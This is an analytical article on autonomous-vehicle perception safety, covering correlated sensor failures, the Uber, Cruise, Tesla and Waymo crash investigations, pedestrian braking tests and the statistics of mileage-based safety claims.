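|---|---|---|
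| 0 | 1 in 650 hours | 1,200 |
| 0.001 | 1 in 3 million hours | 5.8 million |
| 0.01 | 1 in 30 million hours | 57 million |
| 0.1 | 1 in 260 million hours | 510 million |
| 1 | 1 in 1 billion hours | 1.9 billion |

Berk and colleagues expect sensors that work on different physical principles to be only weakly dependent, and conclude that redundancy would still considerably reduce the testing required. This is consistent with the table, where even at ρ = 0.01 the test is 34 times shorter than for the whole system. But it would still take 57 million hours instead of 1,200. Even a correlation of 0.001 is enough to remove most of the saving predicted in Mobileye's argument.

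Gottschalk and colleagues reach a similar result for two subsystems, where a correlation of 0.01 limits the reduction in testing to a factor of about 100. They add that showing the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. A developer could avoid that testing only by justifying independence another way, such as with physical arguments about what can blind each sensor, but these arguments may overlook a shared cause of failure.

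The calculation also assumes that all three sensors work. Berk and colleagues warn that a camera at night or a dirty lidar may perform poorly for long periods. If one sensor detects nothing 20% of the time and the car keeps the two-out-of-three rule, the system will miss any object that either of the other sensors misses during that time. With one error in 650 hours per sensor, the system would miss an object about once in 1,600 hours instead of once in a billion. To prevent this, the car would have to recognise that the sensor had failed, then change its rule, slow down or stop.

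### Learning error rates without labels

Dependence between sensors' errors is difficult to measure on the road because someone has to establish which objects were there. Berk and colleagues propose estimating sensor errors without labels, from the pattern of agreement between sensors in data from a whole fleet. If two sensors report an object and a third does not, the third has probably missed it, and millions of such cases can be used to estimate each sensor's error rates.

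Estimating error rates from the sensors' combined reports gives correct results only if the model adequately describes how the sensors' errors depend on each other. Three sensors that each report "object" or "nothing" produce eight possible combinations, whose frequencies provide seven independent numbers. A model that assumes independent errors already has seven unknowns: three detection rates, three false alarm rates and the frequency of objects. This leaves no data to check whether the errors are independent. Five sensors provide 31 numbers for 11 unknowns, which is enough to test the assumption. However, a pedestrian missed by all the sensors still produces the same record as an empty road.

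*Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities Without Ground Truth* tested the method on real data from five sensors with an overlapping field of view, using a high-resolution lidar and human labels as the reference. Labelled tests like this are valuable because they can include pedestrians that every sensor misses. The 2023 paper *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth* also addresses estimating reliability in field tests without a reference.

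### Driving with cameras alone

Supporters of camera-only driving point out that people drive by sight, and that cameras are cheap and provide the detail needed to classify objects. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has also argued that radar and lidar reduce safety because the software has to choose which sensor to rely on when they disagree.

In the Bayesian example, this last argument is right when the software fails to recognise fog. The camera's report alone gives a probability of 0.48 in fog. Adding a lidar that detects nothing should lower it only to 0.42, but such software lowers it to 0.16. The misalignment results in *MultiCorrupt* also show that badly combined data can do considerable harm. But another sensor can never make the decisions of ideal software worse on average, because the software can ignore it. This makes the argument one against poor fusion more than against additional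 sensors.

Cassel and colleagues argue that only redundant sensor hardware can satisfy the safety requirements for perception at Levels 3 to 5. Low sun or fog can affect every camera facing the same way, and therefore all the networks in a camera-only ensemble.

A camera-only car also has to recognise when its sensors are failing. Tesla began replacing cameras and radar with cameras alone in mid-2021 and introduced software to detect poor visibility, according to *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), a report by the American road safety regulator NHTSA. After examining crashes in conditions such as glare, the agency raised concerns that the software fails to detect poor visibility or warns the driver too late. In March 2026 it moved the investigation, which covers about 2.4 million vehicles, to the next stage.

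Tesla said in April 2025 that a method it calls "direct photon-counting" prevents glare from reducing camera performance. Better processing of the sensor's raw signal could preserve detail that ordinary image processing discards, but it cannot restore detail where the sensor has saturated, and it would not let the camera see through fog.

NHTSA's findings concern a driver assistance system, in which the driver is supposed to notice what the cameras miss. They do not establish that radar would have prevented the crashes, since radar can also miss a stationary vehicle. A direct test would be to record the same drives with cameras, radar and lidar, then count how many objects the other sensors detect that the camera system misses, and how many false alarms they add.

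## What crash investigations show about perception

When a car with automated driving software hits someone, investigators can request the data it recorded. At best, these data show what each sensor detected, how the software classified it, and how the planner, which chooses the car's path and speed, responded. Parts of such records are public for four American crashes or groups of crashes. This evidence concerns whole vehicles and does not establish how an ensemble of convolutional networks performed, because the published accounts do not identify which networks made the detections.

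### Uber in Tempe: a pedestrian with changing labels

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, had one lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, and its software fused the data from all three types of sensor. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's log. This timeline comes from NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

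| Seconds before impact | Sensor and class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar: vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Lidar: other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Lidar: vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Lidar: vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Lidar: alternately vehicle and other | Alternately stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Lidar: bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Lidar: bicycle | Along the left lane |
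| 1.5 | Lidar: other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Lidar: bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system reported no sensor faults, and the radar detected Herzberg when the car was roughly 110 metres away. But the software never classified her as a pedestrian, and each time it changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, which would have shown that she was walking towards the car's lane. It then predicted her path from the new classification alone. The software could assume by default that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane, but it treated an "other" object as stationary because it gave such objects no goal.

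A correct prediction 2.6 seconds before impact would have been just early enough for the car to stop. Judging by the recorded speeds, the car was then about 50 metres from the point of impact. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and limited how quickly the braking could build up. Under those limits, stopping from the car's speed of 44.6 mph (72 km/h) takes about 42 metres, if the brakes respond without delay.

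At 1.5 seconds before impact, the planner generated a path around the object. At 1.2 seconds, the car could no longer steer past Herzberg, and the software detected an emergency. It then suppressed braking for one second, to verify the hazard and give the human operator time to take over, but did not alert the operator. Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced this delay because it feared false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. After the delay, the software was designed to brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that could still prevent the collision, and otherwise to sound an alert and slow the car gradually. The car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h).

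Removing the one-second delay alone would not have prevented the collision. Within Uber's limits, braking from 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph, mainly because the braking had to build up slowly. Without those limits, the car would have needed about 21 of the remaining 22 metres to stop, based on the braking performance that the Tempe police calculated for this car and road. Allowing for the time brakes take to engage, it might have come close to stopping.

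Uber relied on the operator as a backup, but she was looking down for most of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, with Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. Uber had also removed a layer of redundancy by switching off Volvo's emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash but assumed ideal sensors, so the simulations could not test whether its detector would have recognised a person pushing a bicycle in the dark.

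The crash provides even less evidence about camera networks, because all the classifications in the timeline come from radar or lidar. Herzberg becomes visible in the forward camera's recording only about two seconds before impact, more than three seconds after the lidar first detected her. However, investigators who visited the site at the same hour could see much better than a dashboard camera's recording suggested, so video is a poor guide to what was visible. The NTSB describes how the system combined the sensors' data but does not give the number or type of networks, or their confidence scores.

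Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes. According to Fortune (2019), the company told the NTSB that the new version would have identified Herzberg correctly and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before impact. Uber made this assessment itself, already knowing the details of the crash.

### Cruise in San Francisco: a person under the car

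On 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car ran over her, stopped for a moment, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent and released the firm's technical report with many passages redacted (Cruise, 2024).

The Cruise car's perception worked well until a Nissan hit the pedestrian. A lidar detected her 38.3 seconds before the Cruise car struck her. The software classified her correctly and tracked her as she crossed the car's lane and paused in front of the Nissan. It also predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision. But the planner checked only whether either would enter the Cruise car's path, not where a collision might throw her.

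The Nissan hit the pedestrian 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. Within a second, the Cruise car's software began to lose track of her, and it last classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before contact. It then detected an unknown object and occupied space ahead, and sent braking and steering commands 0.25 seconds before contact. This slowed the car only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph.

The car could have avoided her by braking alone only if it had sent the brake command at least 0.78 seconds before contact, about when she landed in its lane. Exponent concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable and that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided it either. Earlier braking could still have lowered the impact speed, but Exponent did not calculate by how much.

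Moving again after the first stop was a separate error. The car's collision detection software determined the side of the impact from the last tracking data, which came mainly from lidar. The woman was lying low in front of the car, and only her raised leg was in view of the relevant lidars, so the software classified the collision as a side impact. It therefore made the car pull over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. The car was already in that lane, but an error in its map caused the software to move it anyway.

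During this movement, the car reached 7.7 mph. A wide-angle camera on its left side captured the woman's feet and lower legs from the collision until the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. The car finally stopped because the left rear wheel was turning differently from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction.

Cruise's software treated all objects other than vehicles as pedestrians when it chose its response to a collision. Exponent therefore ruled out the unstable classification as a contributing factor in the dragging, but the error in the person's position did contribute. Grouping classes this way can prevent the kind of error that affected the Uber car, but it does not help if the software misjudges where a person is.

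In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software, which ran on 950 vehicles, according to NHTSA. Cruise warned in its filing that the problem could recur after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path. The recall concerned the car's response after a collision, not its general ability to detect people lying in the road.

The redactions hide many of the inputs to the collision detection software, much of the planner's design and the number of camera views. Exponent also did not have time to evaluate every relevant part of the software. Koopman (2024) used the report to reconstruct the events for a safety engineering conference. He notes that the report excludes Cruise's safety engineering and operational safety practices, but he found enough detail to draw safety lessons that are not obvious from its conclusions.

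### Tesla: when the cameras cannot see

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) uses only cameras, and its degradation detection software is supposed to warn the driver when glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras. If the software misses fog, the driver may not know that the cameras are impaired. False alarms may cause the car to warn the driver or brake for no reason.

NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) in October 2024 after four crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian. It had identified nine crashes by the time it upgraded the inquiry in March 2026. In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

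A late alert may be useless. Exponent's analysis of the Cruise crash assumes that drivers take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. At 60 mph (97 km/h), a car travels 54 to 80 metres before the driver begins to brake.

Tesla started work on an update to its degradation detection on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had already had it, and would probably have made no difference in the other six. "Affected" could mean that the driver would have been warned earlier, rather than that the crash would have been avoided.

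The new stage of the inquiry, an engineering analysis, focuses on whether the system detects impaired visibility and leaves the driver enough time to respond (NHTSA, 2026). It covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, up from 2.4 million at the previous stage.

In July, the regulator sent Tesla a long list of questions. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) concentrates on conditions that the car cannot clear. It treats general rain and darkness separately because wipers and headlamps can deal with them. The questions go well beyond the number of crashes:

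- For two versions of the degradation detection, called Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker, how many correct warnings, false alarms and missed cases did Tesla count, and at what threshold?
- How long does the system take to recognise an obscured view after it appears, and how long before it alerts the driver?
- How far away can it detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and glare, compared with clear conditions?
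- Why did Tesla change one warning from red to yellow in 2024 and remove its chime?
- Did changes that reduced false braking make missed hazards more common?

Without the counts for both errors, a drop in false braking says little about safety.

NHTSA also requested material on an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limitations of a camera-only system. The title alone is not evidence that radar would have helped.

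Tesla had until 12 August to answer. On 6 August, NHTSA (2026) extended the deadline for the question about false braking to 23 September, because Tesla needed more time to find studies of whether its changes had worked. By early October there was no public sign of a recall or a decision to close the inquiry.

The public documents do not contain the videos, confidence scores or planned paths for the nine crashes, so it is impossible to tell from them whether the cameras recorded too little detail or the networks failed to use the detail in the images. Another network could help only in the second case.

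### Waymo in Santa Monica: a child behind a car

On the morning of 23 January 2026, an unoccupied Waymo robotaxi hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She reported minor injuries. The weather was clear, the road was dry and it was daylight.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives preliminary findings based partly on video from the school and the Waymo. The student got out of the last of five cars queuing on the other side of the road and crossed quickly between that car and the Chevrolet Suburban in front of it. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h). It braked, hit her near its right headlamp, and stopped almost immediately. NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

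Waymo says its car detected the girl immediately and braked hard, slowing from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Robotaxi Strikes Child Near Santa Monica Elementary School* (2026) quotes the company's account of the braking, and The Washington Times (2026) reported its claim that the system had detected the child. The NTSB's findings confirm the initial speed and the braking, but not the time of detection or the speed at impact. They describe the Suburban as part of a queue, while Waymo described a double-parked SUV.

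Even if Waymo's figures are right, detection speed is not the only factor, because a small difference in the car's speed can matter a lot when someone appears at close range. Hard braking from 17 to 6 mph takes about 3 metres and a little over half a second. The same braking would have stopped a car travelling at 15 mph within that distance, because the square of the speed falls in proportion to distance at constant braking, and 15² is less than 17² − 6². This comparison assumes that both cars start braking at the same point and that the girl is in the same place.

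The crash happened in a 25-mph school zone, about 40 feet (12 metres) past the end of a 15-mph zone. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* infers that the car was probably speeding moments earlier. At a steady 17 mph, it would have left the 15-mph zone about 1.6 seconds before impact. This inference is plausible, but NTSB has not published the car's speed in the 15-mph zone.

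NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened a separate inquiry and concentrates on the planner. The agency is examining whether the car was cautious enough near a school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby. It is also examining compliance with speed limits and the car's response after the impact. No one has disclosed which sensor first detected the girl, how the software classified her, or when it ordered the car to brake.

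### What another detector could have changed

The four cases failed at different stages, so a second camera network would not have been equally useful in each.

| Case | Main known weakness | Possible benefit of another camera network |
|---|---|---|
| Uber | Changing classes, discarded history, suppressed braking | Uncertain, because other sensors had already detected her |
| Cruise | Pedestrian hidden from lidar and placed at the wrong side | Real, if it had tracked the legs visible to one camera |
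| Tesla | Impaired cameras and late or missing warnings | Small if the images contained too little detail |
| Waymo | Child hidden by vehicles until shortly before impact | None while she was completely hidden |

The Tempe crash also shows the danger of grouping boxes by class before a vote, as Casado-García and Heras's procedure does. If one network had labelled Herzberg a vehicle, another a bicycle and a third an unknown object, the consensus rule would have dropped all three detections. Software that groups boxes by position first could keep the object and its history, which the planner needs to predict her path.

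In the San Francisco crash, a network that recognised the woman's legs could not have prevented the dragging if the software that chose the collision response still used only the lidar track. Similarly, raising an ensemble's detection rate may not improve the car's behaviour if a later stage discards or misclassifies the result.

The additional Tesla crashes come closest to a coincident failure. FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, and the degradation detection failed to warn the driver in time. Both functions depend on the cameras, so the same glare or fog can impair both. A warning system with its own sensor might be less vulnerable, but it would add its own false alarms.

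For the Waymo crash, adding a rule might be more useful than adding a network. A planner can slow the car near gaps between parked cars, where a child could be hidden, before any detector could pick the child up. The drawback is that the car would also slow down for many gaps from which nobody emerges.

### Why crash reports cannot give a failure rate

Crash investigations examine only cases in which every safeguard that could have prevented the crash failed. For an ensemble, this makes the networks' errors look much more dependent than they are. Suppose that network A misses 1,000 of 100,000 pedestrians and network B detects 900 of those 1,000, so the error dependence α is 0.1. If the car brakes whenever either network detects someone, only the remaining 100 pedestrians are at risk from a shared miss. Both networks failed in every crash caused this way, and the 900 pedestrians whom only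 B detected don't appear in the crash reports. An investigator who looked only at those crashes would therefore estimate α as 1.

NHTSA's Tesla crash files also cannot show how often the degradation detection's warning works. If it had warned a driver early enough, there might have been no crash to investigate.

NHTSA also believes that limitations in Tesla's internal data and labelling could have led to under-reporting of crashes during part of the period. In a June 2026 letter, Senator Markey's office (2026) cited a Reuters investigation and criticised gaps in NHTSA's collection of data on automated vehicles. The office also accused Tesla of promoting FSD with misleading statistics, which is a political criticism and not a finding by NHTSA.

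A company's first account of a crash can be incomplete. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired by Cruise and its parent company, found that Cruise representatives did not mention the dragging in their first meeting with NHTSA or in several others, but intended to let the full video show it. The firm also found that poor internet connections probably prevented officials from seeing the video clearly in three of the meetings. It did not interview the regulators.

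NHTSA allows Tesla to request confidential treatment for business information and submit a redacted public version, so the public may never see all the thresholds and error counts the agency demanded in July. Redaction can protect legitimate trade secrets, but it also prevents outside researchers from checking whether an update reduced missed hazards or only changed the balance of errors.

Investigations are slow compared with software development. The NTSB took 20 months to complete its report on the Tempe crash, and by then Uber had changed the software. Findings about an old version may not apply to the cars now on the road, and investigators have usually not examined the company's claims about the new version in as much detail.

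Calculating a failure rate also requires knowing how often the system faced the relevant situation. Nine crashes in 10 million miles of glare, fog and dust would be one every 1.1 million miles, but nine in a billion miles would be one every 111 million. If crashes occur independently at a constant rate, random variation makes nine observed crashes compatible with an expected number between about 4 and 17. The unknown mileage can change the estimated rate far more. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but not for mileage in poor visibility.

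The Uber case shows why knowing how much a company's cars have driven may not be enough to estimate how often their software fails to recognise people. Before the crash, Uber's cars had driven that test route about 50,000 times, but it is unknown how often they met someone pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from a crosswalk. One death in 50,000 trips therefore gives some indication of the route's risk, but not of how often the software would fail to recognise such a person.

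## Track tests and road mileage

Crash reports record failures but not how many times a car could have failed. Engineers running a track test know both, because they decide how often the car meets a pedestrian. On public roads, companies can at least record how many miles their cars drive. Both kinds of evidence concern whole vehicles. The track tests described here evaluate driver assistance systems in ordinary cars, and the road figures come mainly from Waymo's driverless taxis.

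### A pedestrian braking test

The American test, defined in NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program Final Decision Notice* (2024), uses adult and child dummies with moving limbs in six scenes:

| Scene | Dummy's speed | Car's speed by day | Car's speed in the dark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult crosses from the right, quarter overlap with the car's front | 5 km/h | 10–60 km/h | 10–60 km/h |
| Adult crosses from the right, half overlap | 5 km/h | 10–60 km/h | 10–60 km/h |
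| Adult runs across from the left | 8 km/h | 10–60 km/h | 10–60 km/h |
| Child runs out from behind an obstruction on the right | 5 km/h | 10–60 km/h | 10–40 km/h |
| Adult stands in the car's path, facing away | 0 | 10–60 km/h | 10–60 km/h |
| Adult walks ahead of the car, facing away | 5 km/h | 10–60 km/h | 10–60 km/h |

The car's speed increases in steps of 10 km/h, with one run at each speed, for a total of 36 runs in daylight and 34 in the dark with low-beam headlamps and no street lighting. If the car touches the dummy, testing stops and the car fails for that lighting condition.

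A perfect score in so few runs is weak evidence of a low failure rate. If all runs were equally hard and independent, a car that hit the dummy in 2% of runs would still pass the daylight test 48% of the time. Every run includes the dummy, so the test cannot measure phantom braking on an empty road. NHTSA checks for needless braking only in its separate tests of braking for vehicles.

In September 2026, NHTSA published its first pedestrian protection results, in which 102 models from 10 manufacturers met the criteria. According to the agency's *Pedestrian Safety Test Results for 2027 Vehicle Models*, testers strike the hood, windshield area and bumper with dummy heads and legs to measure how badly the car would injure someone it hits. The tests do not measure braking or detection, so a car without cameras could pass. The announcement does not give the number of models that failed.

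The 2026 Tesla Model Y was the first model to pass the braking test, according to Auto123's *Tesla Model Y first model to pass new NHTSA safety tests*. Tesla ran the tests itself and NHTSA reviewed the data. The agency plans to begin its own testing with 2027 models, having postponed the new programme to that year (NHTSA, 2025). The pass shows that a camera-based system can stop for dummies in the dark at up to 60 km/h, at least in the test scenes. These do not include glare, fog or dust, which NHTSA is investigating in Tesla's Full Self-Driving.

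### Darkness and reflective clothing

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, introduced a separate night test in 2022. An adult dummy crosses the road in front of a car travelling at 12 or 25 mph (19 or 40 km/h), or walks along the edge of the lane as the car approaches at 25 or 37 mph (40 or 60 km/h). The surrounding light stays below 1 lux, about the level of a full moon. Testers repeat each run five times and score the average reduction in speed, so a car that slows sharply before hitting the dummy gets some credit, though it would fail NHTSA's test.

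In IIHS's nighttime test of pedestrian braking, 4 of the first 23 models earned the top rating, 7 the second, 8 a basic rating and 4 no credit (*Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake*, 2022). In daylight, 19 of the same 23 had earned one of the top two ratings. On public roads, cars with pedestrian braking had over a quarter fewer pedestrian crashes overall than cars without it, but the two groups had the same crash risk on unlit roads at night. These figures are for cars sold several years ago, and newer systems may perform better.

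In a later IIHS experiment, three SUVs from 2023 drove towards dummies at 25 mph at night. Smith (2025), in *High-Visibility Clothes Are 'Invisible' to Autobrake Systems, Says IIHS*, reports that the Honda CR-V and Mazda CX-5 hit the dummy in most runs. They slowed when the dummy wore black but drove into it when it wore reflective stripes. The Subaru Forester hit the dummy in only one run, when the dummy wore reflective clothing.

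IIHS could only speculate that the moving strips confused the sensors. If so, some detectors may have more trouble recognising people in clothing that helps drivers recognise them. The Subaru's result suggests that its sensors still recorded enough to find most of these dummies. But the cars differed in more than their networks, so the test does not show whether a second network would have helped the other two cars.

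### The mileage needed to show a low failure rate

Suppose a car has a fatal crash with probability r in each mile, independently of every other mile. The probability of driving n miles without one is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−rn) when r is small. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below r, a tester needs enough miles that a car with rate r would have had only a 5% chance of completing them without a death:

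e^(−rn) = 0.05, so n = 2.996 / r, or about 3 / r

American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. In the best-known result of their study for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

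The 95% confidence level limits how often an unsafe car would pass the test, but it is not the probability that a car that passed is safe.

If a death occurs during the test, the tester needs more miles. The condition for at most one death is e^(−rn)(1 + rn) = 0.05, which gives n = 4.74 / r. The same approach gives the other values:

| Deaths during the test | Miles needed to claim the human rate |
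|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

The company has to choose one of these tests in advance. If it instead plans to stop at 275 million miles if there have been no deaths, but continue to 435 million if there has been one, a car with the same death rate as human drivers passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

Software updates are a bigger problem because the formula assumes that r stays the same. Strictly, each new version starts again at zero miles. Waymo's fleet drove roughly 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, and at that pace it could cover Kalra and Paddock's distance in less than a year and a half. But if a software version were in use for only three months, 50 million miles without a death would show only that its death rate was below about 6 per 100 million miles, a limit more than five times the human rate. Mobileye's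 proposal to test separate sensor channels would reduce the required mileage only if the channels' errors were nearly independent.

### Adding evidence from before the test

Developers usually know something about a car before it reaches public roads, for instance from simulations or checks of a simple backup system. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) combined such knowledge with road mileage using conservative Bayesian inference. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) extended this method to software updates and new cities.

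Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a complete prior distribution, which gives a probability for every possible failure rate before the test. An assessor can rarely justify so much detail. In the conservative version, the assessor states only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers. The method then uses the prior distribution that fits this belief and leads to the lowest confidence after the test.

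For driving without a death, the worst case puts the 90% exactly at the engineering goal and the other 10% just above the human rate. The odds in favour of the safe car then start at 9 to 1 and have to reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence, so the test only has to roughly double them. If p is the human rate, ε the goal and θ the prior confidence, the miles needed are

n = ln(19(1 − θ) / θ) / (p − ε)

| Prior confidence that the goal has been met | Miles without a death |
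|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

With a prior confidence of 90%, the method requires a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's mileage. With 10% it requires nearly twice as much, and with 95% it requires no driving, because the assessor is already confident enough in the claim. The reduction in mileage is therefore justified only to the extent that the prior is. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior partly on safety subsystems simple enough to verify without machine learning. A developer who based the 90% on the claim that several networks fail independently would be building an unproven assumption into the result.

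A death during the test greatly increases the mileage this method requires. After one death, the car must drive about 1.6 billion miles to claim the human rate with a prior confidence of 90%. The worst-case prior now places that 90% on a car so safe that a death would be almost impossible, so the death is strong evidence against that belief. In another example, 43 deaths occur during a test meant to show a rate 20% below the human one. Kalra and Paddock's approach requires about 5 billion miles, and the conservative method requires 79 billion.

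After an update, the old mileage still counts if the assessor has good reason to believe the new version is no worse. Suppose the old version has driven the required 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is 99% confident that the new version is at least as safe, it needs another 19 million miles. At 80% confidence, it needs another 170 million, more than the old version needed. Retraining a network can add errors as well as remove them, so even 99% confidence needs supporting evidence.

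Companies also count disengagements, which are times when a human driver takes over from the software. These are common enough to show a trend, but Zhao and colleagues reject it as the basis for a safety claim. As the software improves, a test driver may trust it more, pay less attention and fail to take over when necessary. Disengagements could then fall even though the remaining errors had become more dangerous.

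### Waymo's pedestrian injury rate

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares the injury crashes in those miles with the number expected at the rate of human drivers in the same areas. The last column gives the 95% range from random variation in Waymo's count, treating the expected number as exact:

| People injured | Expected crashes | Waymo crashes | Reduction | 95% range |
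|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Cyclists | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Motorcyclists | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |

Waymo's cars had one pedestrian injury crash in about 39 million miles, against one in 2.9 million for human drivers. An earlier peer-reviewed Waymo study of 56.7 million miles, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, found a similar reduction of 92% in pedestrian injury crashes.

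The expected number includes a correction for the 32% of human injury crashes that, according to a national estimate, go unreported to the police. Without this correction, the expected number would fall from 93 to about 63, and the reduction would still be 89%. An error in the correction could change the estimate somewhat but could not explain most of the difference.

Other limitations are harder to quantify. Waymo adjusts the benchmark for where its cars drive within each city, but not for the time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night. The comparison excludes freeways, and the cities have little snow. The human benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it does not show that the cars are safer than a sober, attentive person. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have reservations because the cars use only pre-mapped urban roads and catastrophic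 crashes are rare. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison of deaths.

The company does the calculations, but it uses crash reports that it must file with NHTSA, and it publishes the data so that others can reproduce the results. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types for driverless cars from several companies with that for human drivers. This comparison doesn't require mileage figures, but without them it cannot show whether crashes have become rarer.

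### Why few crashes need not mean few missed pedestrians

A missed detection usually injures a pedestrian only if the pedestrian is in the car's path, the car is moving too fast for the planner to compensate, and the pedestrian fails to step aside. Waymo also combines cameras, lidar and radar, so another sensor can detect a pedestrian whom the camera network misses.

Very different perception systems could therefore have the same number of crashes. If all seven pedestrian crashes resulted from late detections, and one late detection in two led to an injury, there were 14 late detections in 271 million miles; if only one in 1,000 did, there were 7,000. Some of the crashes may have had nothing to do with perception. In Santa Monica, according to Waymo, the car detected the girl as soon as she emerged from behind a vehicle but still hit her.

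The 93% reduction is strong evidence about the whole service on its current streets, but it does not measure the error dependence α of any two networks. If two camera networks shared nearly all their misses, lidar and cautious driving could still keep the injury rate low, but the rate might rise if the company removed the lidar or moved to faster roads.

### Counting encounters instead of frames

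Developers can measure perception more directly by counting the pedestrians that the system fails to detect in recorded drives, since these failures are much more common than injuries. They should count whole encounters rather than individual frames, because consecutive frames are not independent trials.

A detector processes a million frames in 10,000 encounters of 100 frames each. If it missed nobody, the 3/r rule would put its miss rate below 3 in a million when applied to frames, but only below 3 in 10,000 when applied to encounters. Even encounters are not fully independent if many take place at the same crossing on the same evening.

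In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) apply a similar principle to a safety monitor, which allows or overrules the car's planned path. They count each of the monitor's decisions as a trial, instead of each camera or lidar sample. They add that successive decisions may still be connected, so independence is "only approximate, at best".

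Salako and Muhammad also warn against logs that record failures without their type. In their made-up example, a monitor makes 50,000 decisions with two false alarms and two missed hazards. A log that recorded only "four failures" would not show whether the monitor had missed four hazards or none. They show that relying on such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to be cautious.

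### Replaying recorded drives

Engineers can test a new detector on old recordings by comparing its boxes with a reference. Labelling every pedestrian in millions of frames would be expensive, but later frames can provide part of the reference. If a person is clearly visible at 15 metres, the software can trace that person's path back through the recording and check whether the detector found them at 40 metres. A reviewer then needs to check only the doubtful cases, such as those where a parked van may have hidden the person at 40 metres.

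A second detector can reveal further misses. Suppose that, after reviewers remove the false detections, network A has found 900 pedestrians and network B has found 880, with 850 found by both. Then A missed at least the 30 pedestrians only B found, and B missed at least the 50 only A found. The comparison does not show how many pedestrians both networks missed.

If networks A and B both detect 850 people, A alone detects another 50, and B alone detects another 30, the number missed by both depends on how their errors are related. If the errors are independent, the expected number is 50 × 30 / 850, or about 2. If B misses half of the people A misses, the number is 30, because the 30 people only B detected are the other half. The recorded detections are the same in both cases, but later frames can expose some of the shared misses when the car gets closer.

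To estimate how often both networks miss the same pedestrian or vehicle, people have to label a random sample of the recordings without relying on either network's boxes. To show that these shared misses occur in fewer than one encounter in 10,000, they need about 30,000 labelled encounters under the 3/r rule, even if they find no shared misses.

Replay works less well when the new detector would have changed the car's behaviour. If the car had braked two seconds earlier, it would have been further back in every later frame, and the pedestrian might have reacted differently, so the stored images no longer show what the cameras would have recorded. Engineers then have to simulate what would have happened, and the result depends on how they model the movement of the car and the people around it.

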